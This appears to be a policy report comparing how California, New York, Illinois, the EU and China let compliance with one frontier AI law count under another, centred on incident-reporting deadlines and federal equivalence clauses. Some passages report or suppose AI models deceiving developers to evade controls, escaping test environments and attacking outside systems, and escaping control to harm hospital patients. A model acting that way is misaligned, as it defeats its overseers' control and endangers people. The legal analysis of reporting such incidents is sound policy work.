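# When compliance with one frontier AI law counts under another: equivalence and mutual recognition across US states, the EU and China

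## What does it mean for compliance with one AI law to count under another?

Developers of the most capable AI models are subject to several sets of rules at once. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on what they call frontier models, the European Union covers many of the same models in its AI Act, and China requires providers to register certain AI services with its internet regulator. Because these rules overlap, legislators and companies have looked for ways to make work done to comply with one count under another. A legal provision that does this, fully or partly, is a recognition clause. All three state laws contain one, and each clause refers to federal rules. Other methods are weaker, and some have no legal force.

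Suppose that in early 2027 intruders copy the weights of a frontier model, the numerical parameters needed to run it. The developer operates in all three states and in Europe, and it has signed the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the AI Act. So far the theft has hurt nobody. The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the developer five days from becoming aware of the breach to send a first report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer does not have to report the theft to any of the three states under their frontier laws.

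The reason is a condition that is easy to miss. Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law better known as SB 53, a theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois copied the condition. (It is missing from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), an otherwise useful law-firm comparison of the three laws, so a reader of it would think the states' duty wider than it is.)

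If the thieves then use the model in an attack that injures someone, the developer must report to Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering the incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of New York's RAISE Act, allows 72 hours to notify a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also allows 72 hours to notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Counting the AI Office, the developer must report to five authorities under three different deadlines for one theft. If the incident also poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, each state law also requires notice within 24 hours to the police or another suitable body.

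### The five regimes

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law has two tiers. Frontier developers are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including fine-tuning. They must publish a transparency report with each new model and report incidents. Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a set of protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models.

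New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act uses SB 53's definitions and also requires large frontier developers to make a disclosure statement that names their main owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years.

Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It again uses California's definitions, but it also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York does. In New York and Illinois, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for missing documents or unreported incidents. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

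The EU's AI Act applies its heaviest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says these duties include notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting. They have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers by a further year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The *Overview* also says that providers may choose not to follow the Code and demonstrate compliance another way.

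In China, a provider must register an algorithm or a generative AI service with the internet regulator if the service is of a covered kind and the public can use it. This filing duty depends on the service being offered, whereas duties under the other four regimes depend on the model and who trained it.

| Regime | Who is covered | Thresholds | What they must produce | Who receives incident reports | Incident deadline | In force |
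|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; more duties for large ones | 10^26 operations; $500m revenue for "large" | Transparency report; framework and internal-use risk summaries if large | Cal OES | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same, plus a disclosure statement if large | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
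| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit if large | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 10^25 operations, or designation; no revenue test | Safety framework and model reports, under the Code | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days by type of harm, under the Code | 2 August 2025 |
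| China, filing | Providers of covered services open to the public | Type of service | The filing | Internet regulator (filing only) | Not part of the filing | In force |

### How alike the rules are

The more two sets of rules resemble each other, the easier it is to justify recognition. The broadest comparison is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers nine frameworks up to June 2026. Six are state bills (the three above, the vetoed California bill, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts). The others are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a model framework that the developer Anthropic offered to legislators. All nine include four duties: write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess the AI model's risks, and reduce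 them.

CSIS doubts that the EU exported this template. The same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another of the Code's groups and co-wrote California's expert report on frontier AI policy.

The agreement stops at the question of what to govern. The state laws concern catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. It also reaches more models. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the EU's threshold and that one. (Outside estimates of training compute are rough, and the real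 numbers may well be higher.)

Some details in the CSIS paper need checking against the statutes. It lists a typical reporting period of 15 days for Illinois, but SB 315 sets 72 hours, and it dates SB 53 from January 2027 instead of January 2026. It also treats the revenue threshold as a condition for any coverage, although smaller frontier developers must also produce transparency and incident reports. These errors don't affect the main finding. A larger limitation for this report is that none of the nine frameworks is Chinese.

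Lawyers who compare only the state laws disagree about how similar they are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and sees them as a de facto national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes parts of New York's law as a marked departure from California's, with the 72-hour deadline as the leading example. Both descriptions seem fair, because they concern different duties. The document requirements match almost word for word, while the incident rules differ in ways that matter within days of a theft. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, which is slightly too strong because New York, unlike California, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they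 handle each topic.

### The ways in which compliance can carry over

By default, compliance with one AI law does not count under another. New York and Illinois both declare the duties in their laws cumulative with duties under other law, so a developer that has complied with one law must still meet every duty in the next, unless a specific provision makes an exception. The possible exceptions differ in how much discretion they give the authority that would accept compliance with another law.

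Under mutual recognition, two authorities each agree to accept the other's rules, tests or certificates. France and Germany, for example, accept each other's driving licences, so a driver who passed the test in one country may drive in the other. Each country keeps its own traffic law, which visitors must obey.

Equivalence is a finding by one authority that someone else's rule is close enough to its own to accept in its place. The other side need not agree to anything. The usual legal effect is deemed compliance, which means that a developer that meets the other rule is legally treated as having met this one. The three state laws take this approach to federal rules on incident reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would extend it to developers that agree to be bound by EU safety requirements. An authority that has accepted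 a substitute can still object that a developer failed to meet it. To object that the substitute itself is too lenient, the authority would have to withdraw the finding for everyone.

Under a presumption of conformity, the regulator starts by assuming that the developer complies, but may then show that it does not. Article 55 of the AI Act gives this presumption to providers that follow a European harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request), but only for the obligations the standard covers.

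When adherence to another law or code counts only as evidence, the developer must still persuade the regulator that it complies. The EU Code has this status for now. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but under the Code's stated objectives, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A regulator could also treat a safety report written for another government as evidence, even if no clause requires it.

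Finally, a developer can reuse a document by publishing one safety framework under several laws. Each authority judges the text against its own statute, and approval by one has no bearing on the others. Crowell & Moring report, for instance, that OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit all three state laws. The states make this easier by accepting transparency information inside a larger document such as a system card, the technical report that developers publish alongside a model.

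All of these differ from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, though one federal rule could serve for either purpose. If Congress made a federal standard for reporting AI incidents preemptive, California's own reporting duty would give way for every developer, whether or not California approved of the standard. If Cal OES instead designated the standard as equivalent, the state duty would remain law, developers could choose which of the two to follow, and Cal OES would have to revoke the designation if the standard later fell short. Mutual recognition also leaves both sets of rules in force. A presumption, or the use of a report as evidence, goes less far, because the regulator can still find a breach, and reusing a document does not change any law.

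The federal government has so far been more interested in preemption. In December 2025 the White House directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring questions whether such a standard would survive in court without a clear delegation of power from Congress. In Illinois, SB 315 similarly gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so a city such as Chicago cannot add its own rules.

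### The case for and against

The argument for recognition begins with those five authorities. The reporting channels in all three states must cover the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use of the model was involved. The Code requires much more, including the chain of events and the developer's planned response, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In the first days after a theft, the people who understand what happened would be writing up the same facts for several authorities. If one report counted everywhere, they could spend that time containing the damage. The report might also arrive sooner, since a single channel could use the shortest deadline.

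Counting compliance with one state's law under another's may not save developers much. Crowell & Moring already advises them to build one compliance programme for all three states and to plan incident response around the strictest deadline. The savings should be larger between the states and the EU, where the rules differ more, but those differences also make it harder for an authority to call the rules equivalent.

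Opponents can reply that recognition lets weaker rules in. If New York accepted compliance with SB 53 in place of its own deadline, it could hear of an injury 12 days later than it does now. Between the states and the EU, it isn't clear which side has the weaker rules. Only the Code covers a theft of weights that hurts nobody. But the states require a report, even if nobody is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Code's list of reportable incidents does not include such deception unless it leads to a security breach or one of the listed harms. A state that accepted EU reporting as a full substitute would therefore lose one of the few early warnings its law provides.

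Taking the federal route also affects who sees the incident reports. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but it cannot review reports that only a federal agency has received. New York's RAISE Act has a fairly easy fix, which is to require a developer that takes the federal route to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal agency. California has no such requirement.

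## How does California let a federal rule satisfy its incident-reporting duty?

SB 53 allows Cal OES to name a federal reporting standard that developers may follow in place of California's own. This power is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of the state's Business and Professions Code. There is no sign that Cal OES had used it by December 2026, so for now a frontier developer must report incidents to California even if it also reports them to the federal government.

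### From designation to revocation

The process starts when Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, so a designation would take some time and be made publicly. The section says Cal OES "may" adopt such a regulation, but doesn't require it to act when a suitable federal rule appears or set a deadline for deciding.

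The federal document must have reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in section 22757.13, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk by its cause as well as by the scale of the harm. The harm must come from a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. A general federal rule on data breaches could therefore require faster reporting than California does and still not qualify, if it was meant to address only ordinary hacking.

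The reporting standards are harder to compare because SB 53 does not define "substantially equivalent", and reporting rules differ in which events they cover, which developers they bind, how soon a report is due and what it must contain. For example, a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline that left out models deceiving their developers would be stricter than California's on time but weaker on scope. SB 53 gives no guidance on whether the shorter deadline would make up for the gap in coverage, so Cal OES would have to decide.

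A lot depends on that decision, because a developer can then declare to Cal OES that it intends to comply with section 22757.13 by following the designated federal standard. Once it does, it is deemed in compliance "to the extent that" it meets that standard. On the most natural reading, a developer that fully meets the federal standard has fully complied with California's section, even if the federal standard omits something the section requires. One could also argue that the developer gets credit only for the duties that the federal standard matches, but that fits the wording less well, since "to the extent that" describes how far the developer meets the federal standard, not how far the two standards overlap. The same section also requires a 24-hour notice for imminent danger. If Cal OES designated a federal standard without an equivalent notice, a developer could say that it no longer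 owed California that notice either.

Deemed compliance lasts until the developer revokes its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke the regulation once the federal standard no longer meets the tests, although it has to judge whether that has happened.

### A federal 72-hour rule

Suppose a federal agency requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Cal OES has designated the rule. A developer that has chosen the federal route discovers that someone has used a stolen model to injure a person. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour duty does not apply. The developer sends its report to the federal agency on day 10.

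This developer has broken California law, because SB 53 makes it a violation to fail to meet a federal standard the developer has chosen to follow. If it had stayed under the state rule and reported to Cal OES on day 10, it would have met California's 15-day deadline. The table compares the developer's position with some alternatives.

| What the developer does | Federal 72-hour rule | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
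| Never elects the federal route; reports to both authorities on day 10 | Late | On time |
| Elects it; reports to the federal agency on day 2 | On time | Compliant, with nothing sent to Cal OES |
| Elects it; reports to the federal agency on day 10 | Late | Violation |
| Elects it; revokes on day 2, then reports to both on day 10 | Late | Probably on time |

Electing the federal standard would not bind developers if they could miss its deadline and then rely on the state's later one. That is a reason to treat the late federal report as a violation, even though this seems harsh when the report was filed five days before the state's deadline.

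The last row shows a weakness in the drafting. SB 53 sets no notice period for revocation and has no rule for incidents already under way, so a developer that expects to miss the 72-hour federal deadline could apparently return to the state route at hour 71. Deemed compliance ends on revocation, but the sentence that makes a federal failure a state violation has no end point. Read literally, that sentence would hold a developer to the federal deadline in California even after it had left the federal route, though a court would probably not read it that way. Cal OES could try to settle both points in the regulation that makes the designation.

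Enforcement is also difficult. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report would also be in breach but wouldn't face that penalty. California might never find out about either breach, because the report goes to the federal agency and Cal OES cannot see that it arrived on day 10 instead of day 3. California would need the agency to share the report, or an employee to tell the state's Attorney General.

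A developer would not obviously benefit from choosing this route. If the federal rule is binding, the developer has to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway, so electing it spares the developer only a second report with four short items. In exchange, a late federal report also becomes a state violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained in 2025 that even the 15-day deadline was too rigid, because a developer may not know all the facts by then. Confidentiality gives little reason to switch either, since SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. A developer may still want to give one account of an incident to one government, or to keep that account from California, particularly now that the state is suing OpenAI over its safeguards during model testing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*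 (2026) reports.

### What the wording lets in and keeps out

The clause does not depend on Congress, because guidance can qualify. A federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, could publish a reporting guideline, and Cal OES could designate it. A developer that elected to follow the guideline under SB 53 would then break California law by departing from it, even though the guideline is voluntary under federal law.

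The clause covers only the duties in section 22757.13. A large frontier developer on the federal route must still publish its frontier AI framework and transparency reports, and must still send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, because those duties are in section 22757.12. Section 22757.13 tells Cal OES to build the confidential channel for the summaries, but it does not create the duty to send them. The clause also does not affect the whistleblower protections, which SB 53 put in the Labor Code.

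Cal OES can designate only federal documents under the clause, so foreign law and the laws of other states don't qualify. This excludes the EU Code of Practice, even though it is stricter than SB 53 on stolen model weights. The EU's reporting terms could count indirectly if a federal agency copied them into its own guidance and Cal OES designated that guidance. A developer following the guidance would do much the same work as under the EU Code, but it would satisfy California's duty by complying with the federal document.

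### What Cal OES would lose

A federal standard can qualify even if it does not require developers to report to California. The statute expressly allows this, which suggests that the drafters foresaw and accepted the loss of information. Cal OES would know which developers had chosen the federal route, because they must declare it, but not what had gone wrong at those companies.

Incidents that developers report through the federal route would be missing from the yearly summaries that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. Few companies train models large enough for SB 53 to cover, so one large developer's switch to the federal route could remove a big share of the data. Legislators could then mistake a drop in state reports for a drop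 in incidents. Cal OES could reduce the confusion by stating how many developers had elected the federal route, though the statute does not require it to.

California would also lose the chance to pass reports on. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after weighing risks to trade secrets and security. No provision requires a federal agency to share the reports it receives with California, and a state could hardly compel it to.

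California would still receive some information if a large developer no longer reported incidents to Cal OES. Members of the public can report incidents to Cal OES, and employees can go to the Attorney General. The developer would also keep sending Cal OES summaries of the potential risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

The simplest protection is for Cal OES to use its existing discretion and decline to designate a federal standard until the agency concerned agrees to share reports. It is less clear that Cal OES could require each developer to send it a copy, because SB 53 treats a developer as compliant if it has declared its intent to meet the federal standard and does so, and lists no other condition.

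### How the clause entered the bill

The clause was added late and attracted almost no attention. On 2 September 2025, SB 53 still required developers to report incidents to the Attorney General, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of that version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The analysis mentions no federal alternative. Three days later the Assembly amended the bill heavily, moved incident reporting to Cal OES and sent the text back to committee.

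The earlier analysis omits the federal clause, but this alone does not prove much about when the clause was added. The floor analysis of the amended text, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Legislature, 2025), lists 13 changes and leaves out the clause too, although it was in the bill by then. The only trace of it there is a line in the cost estimate saying that Cal OES would adopt regulations "if warranted". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the final Senate vote, does not mention the clause either. The change of agency is better evidence for the date. Cal OES had no part in incident reporting in the 2 September version, so a clause giving it the power to accept a federal substitute almost certainly dates from 5 September.

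The same amendments narrowed the duty that a federal standard has to match by limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to cases in which someone is harmed. A federal rule can therefore be fairly narrow and still count as equivalent.

Of the legislative analyses, only the one by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains the clause. It says that the power to designate federal rules may lay the framework for a national standard on reporting adverse events. (It also describes the test as "equivalent or stricter", dropping the word "substantially", which makes it sound tighter than it is.)

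It is less clear who asked for the clause. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the committee's 11 September hearing, records Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, saying that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the Governor's administration and other stakeholders. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking for a much broader form of recognition, but the committee's analysis does not connect that letter to the clause. Nobody at the hearing discussed the clause. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said that ideally one federal regulation would apply everywhere, but that he did not expect this soon. Anthropic, which supported the bill, also told the committee that it would prefer frontier safety to be handled federally.

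The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 29 to 8, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025).

Governor Newsom (2025) gave the fullest official reason for the clause in his *SB 53 Signing Message*. He wrote that if the federal government adopted standards that maintained or exceeded the bill's protections, further action would be needed so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He presented the clause as meeting that need for incident reports. For the rest of the statute, he asked the Legislature to watch federal developments and align state law with any federal standards, while keeping SB 53's own high standards. He evidently did not think the clause would align the whole statute with a federal regime.

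California may also have wanted to protect its law from preemption. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls clauses of this kind a possible safety valve against implied preemption, in which a court infers that a federal statute displaces state law although Congress has not said so. If a state accepts federal compliance, the court has less of a conflict to resolve. The argument is sensible, but until Cal OES designates the federal rule, developers face both duties just as they would without the clause. The clause also doesn't help if Congress expressly preempts state law, as the law firm's argument allows.

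### Where things stood at the end of 2026

Indirect but consistent evidence suggests that Cal OES has designated nothing. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step for the state agencies and named no federal standard that any of them had accepted. Reports on California's AI policy that autumn mention neither a designation nor a proposal for one. However, a law firm's summary does not replace a check of the state's register of proposed regulations, and a proposal filed late in the year could have gone unnoticed.

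*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, examines the wider implementation of SB 53. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES. The report starts from the premise that regulators have to act before they know much about the risks, so a law like SB 53 is valuable partly for the evidence it produces. The summary includes the sorting of incident information in its list of early design choices that will shape California's approach for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. The writers hope California's experience can supply evidence for national policy.

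That reasoning suggests Cal OES should be careful with the clause. If California's reports are meant to inform the federal government, a federal route that leaves California without reports works against that purpose, at least until the federal agency has comparable experience and shares it. The opposing argument is that a federal agency receiving reports from every developer in the country would have better evidence, which California could read along with others. Which argument is right depends mostly on whether the agency would analyse and publish what it received.

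California may also soon change its own standard. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. In response, Newsom ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency in September to recommend changes to state law, including wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Many escapes of this kind fall outside SB 53's current reporting duty. The article says the law requires reports only where there is death, injury or a catastrophic risk that materialises, but it also requires reports of certain deception by a model even if nobody is hurt.

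The resulting 85-page plan came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that it proposes a broader list of reportable incidents and would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The plan would also have the state set its own baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Newsom offered the plan to the federal government as a template, a year after he had described how California would adjust to a federal standard.

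None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the next governor, Xavier Becerra, would be responsible for carrying them out. But the 48-hour proposal would reverse the worked example, because a federal 72-hour rule is stricter than California's current rule but would be a day slower than a 48-hour one. Cal OES would have to decide whether the two were still substantially equivalent. If not, it would have to revoke the designation, and SB 53 provides no transition period for developers that had relied on it. If so, the federal route would give developers more time than the state route, and many more of them would have a reason to take it.

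## What do New York and Illinois accept, and do the states accept each other's compliance?

New York and Illinois, like California, allow compliance with a federal rule to satisfy some of their own duties. None of the three accepts compliance with another state's law. New York's clause nearly copies California's, with one useful addition. Illinois's clause covers its whole statute, but a federal rule would have to do much more to qualify.

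### New York's clause and the office that runs it

The RAISE Act's clause on federal standards is in subdivisions 8 to 10 of the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A developer that elects a designated federal standard is deemed to comply with subdivision 3, which requires the 72-hour report and the 24-hour notice of imminent danger. Every other duty in the Act still applies. Election and revocation work as they do in California. A developer that elects the federal standard but fails to meet it violates the Act.

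New York applies the same equivalence test as California, but to a stricter rule with a 72-hour deadline. A federal standard with a 15-day deadline could match California's current law but would almost certainly fail in New York. A federal agency that wanted its rule to count in both states would have to write it to meet New York's deadline.

New York also requires a copy of each federal report. It would then have a dated record if a federal report was late, which deals with much of California's enforcement problem. But the copy contains only what the federal standard requires. If the federal form did not cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model, New York would not get that information either. The copies should also feed into the yearly public summary of incidents that New York must produce from January 2028.

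The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, decides on designation and has begun work. Large frontier developers must register through its portal by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and in its guidance the department asks for summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Both accounts date from November 2026, and neither mentions a designated federal rule or a proposal for one.

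The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, including information after an incident and sending safety frameworks to the office. Because the federal clause covers only subdivision 3, a new requirement would presumably also bind developers on the federal route. For example, New York could accept a federal first report and still require its own follow-up a month later.

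### Illinois's wider clause

Section 17 ("Interoperability") of the engrossed text of Illinois SB 315 requires the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to designate one or more qualifying federal documents on its website, in consultation with the Attorney General, and to set up a process for developers to declare that they will follow one. The engrossed text predates the final enrolled version, so details may differ in the signed Act.

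Because the clause uses "shall", the agency does not have the choice that Cal OES and DIGIT have. The duty has no practical effect until a federal document meets the conditions, because the agency cannot list one that fails them. After that, a developer could argue that the agency must list it. The agency could still resist to some extent, because it judges what is substantially equivalent and the clause sets no deadline. It could also move faster than its counterparts, since the clause requires a website listing and does not mention a regulation.

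To count in Illinois, the federal document must match the state on incident reporting, take an approach to catastrophic risk that is substantially equivalent to the Act's, and require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal rule that dealt only with incident reports could qualify in California and New York, but not in Illinois, because it would not require audits. It would not qualify there even in 2027, a year before Illinois's own audit duty begins.

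Illinois's own audit suggests what the federal one would have to look like. Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

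A federal law that copied Illinois's audit requirement word for word might fail Illinois's test for accepting that law. Section 17 requires the federal audit to cover risk assessment and "critical safety incident reporting", but Illinois's own audit covers section 10, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. I doubt the agency would read the condition so strictly, but a cautious federal drafter would include incident reporting in the audit.

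In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal document is deemed to comply with "this Act", which includes the framework, the transparency reports and the audit. Read literally, it also includes the whistleblower protections and the yearly disclosure statement, although the conditions for designation mention neither. A federal law that did nothing for whistleblowers could then remove Illinois's protection from the employees of any developer that chose to comply through it. As in California, compliance counts only "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard. A court might read those words as limiting deemed compliance to the duties the federal document covers. It would have a stronger reason to do so than in California, because employees would otherwise lose rights through their employer's choice.

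Illinois's clause is less clear about what happens if a federal document stops qualifying. California and New York must revoke the designation, which ends deemed compliance. Illinois's agency must "issue updated guidance documents", but the clause lists only the developer's own revocation as ending deemed compliance. A developer could therefore claim that its protection continues after the document is removed from the website. The better reading is that the protection ends, because it depends on a designated document, but the legislature did not make this explicit.

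### How the three clauses compare

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency, consulting the Attorney General |
| Must the state designate? | No | No | Yes, if a federal document qualifies |
| Form of designation | Regulation | Regulation | Listing on the agency's website |
| Duties covered | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
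| Must the federal document require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state get a copy of federal reports? | No | Yes | No |
| Developer misses the federal standard | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties are less certain in Illinois than the table suggests. One of the failures SB 315 lists as grounds for a fine is failing to report an incident "as required by Section 15". Suppose the designated federal rule had a 24-hour deadline and a developer reported after 48 hours. The developer would have violated the Act by missing the federal deadline but met section 15's 72-hour deadline, so it isn't clear that the Attorney General could collect a penalty. New York avoids this problem because its fine applies to failures to report as section 1422 requires,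 and that section includes the federal clause.

Illinois therefore offers developers the most relief but is the least likely to grant it soon. The whole-Act coverage also makes electing riskier for a developer, because breaking any requirement of the designated document, even one unrelated to incidents, would violate Illinois law.

### Whether one state's compliance counts in another

None of the three state laws accepts another state's incident report, framework or audit. Their recognition clauses cover only federal laws, regulations and guidance. A developer that sends New York a full report on day 3 must still send California one by day 15, even though California's form requires the same four items.

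Regulators could reduce the work of reporting under the present statutes. Each state must set up a channel for incident reports, and the laws do not stop the three offices from agreeing on a common form that a developer fills in once and sends to each of them. But an office could not count a form sent only to another state as a report to itself.

The wording leaves an indirect route to recognition between states, though it depends on the federal government. Federal guidance could allow developers to report to a state office instead of a federal one. If Cal OES then designated that guidance, a report filed in New York could satisfy California's duty, provided the guidance met the usual tests.

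Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so an Illinois audit satisfies no duty in either state. It can still be useful evidence there, though it may hurt the developer as easily as help it. New York can fine a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, and the New York Attorney General could read about the departure in the auditor's published report.

### One injury, four reports

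Suppose a large frontier developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its models escaped control during internal use and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. All three laws treat loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident.

If other patients are still in danger, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to give notice. One call to the right police or public safety agency could satisfy all three laws, even without a recognition clause, because they use the same open wording and none names a state office for this notice.

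The written reports are less convenient:

- By 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, the developer must report to DIGIT in New York.
- By the same time, it must report to both the emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), written after the governor signed SB 315, confirms the two recipients and the 72 hours.
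- By Tuesday 16 March, it must report to Cal OES in California.

That makes four filings, or five with the emergency notice. If the developer reassesses the risks of using the model internally, it must also send a summary to each state. New York's guidance would make that state's summary due by 30 April. California and Illinois both allow a reasonable schedule other than every three months, so the developer could try to schedule all three summaries for the same date.

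The reporting periods may also start at different times. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start on discovery of the incident. Suppose the hospital's first call raised only a well-founded suspicion, and the developer confirmed the model's role on Friday. By then the developer would have missed the deadline in New York and Illinois, but it could argue that California's period had just begun.

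A federal rule would change the count less than one might expect. The next table leaves out the emergency notice and assumes the developer chooses the federal route wherever a state has made it available.

| Situation | Federal agency | California | New York | Illinois | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Binding federal rule that no state has designated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
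| Federal rule on incidents only, designated by California and New York | 1 | 0 | 1 (copy) | 2 | 4 |
| Federal rule with audits, designated by all three | 1 | 0 | 1 (copy) | 0 | 2 |

If a federal rule covered only incident reports, the developer would file as many reports as it would with no federal rule. The number would fall only if Illinois also accepted the rule. Sending a copy takes less work than writing a new report, so the count slightly understates the benefit in New York.

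### What similar wording achieves without recognition

Developers get most of their practical relief because the legislatures copied each other. New York and Illinois list the same ten topics for a safety framework in the same order and require the same basic facts in a transparency report, so a developer can write one text and publish it for every state. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said it built on California's law to create a "unified benchmark", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). Two months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that because California and New York had aligned their laws, developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted.

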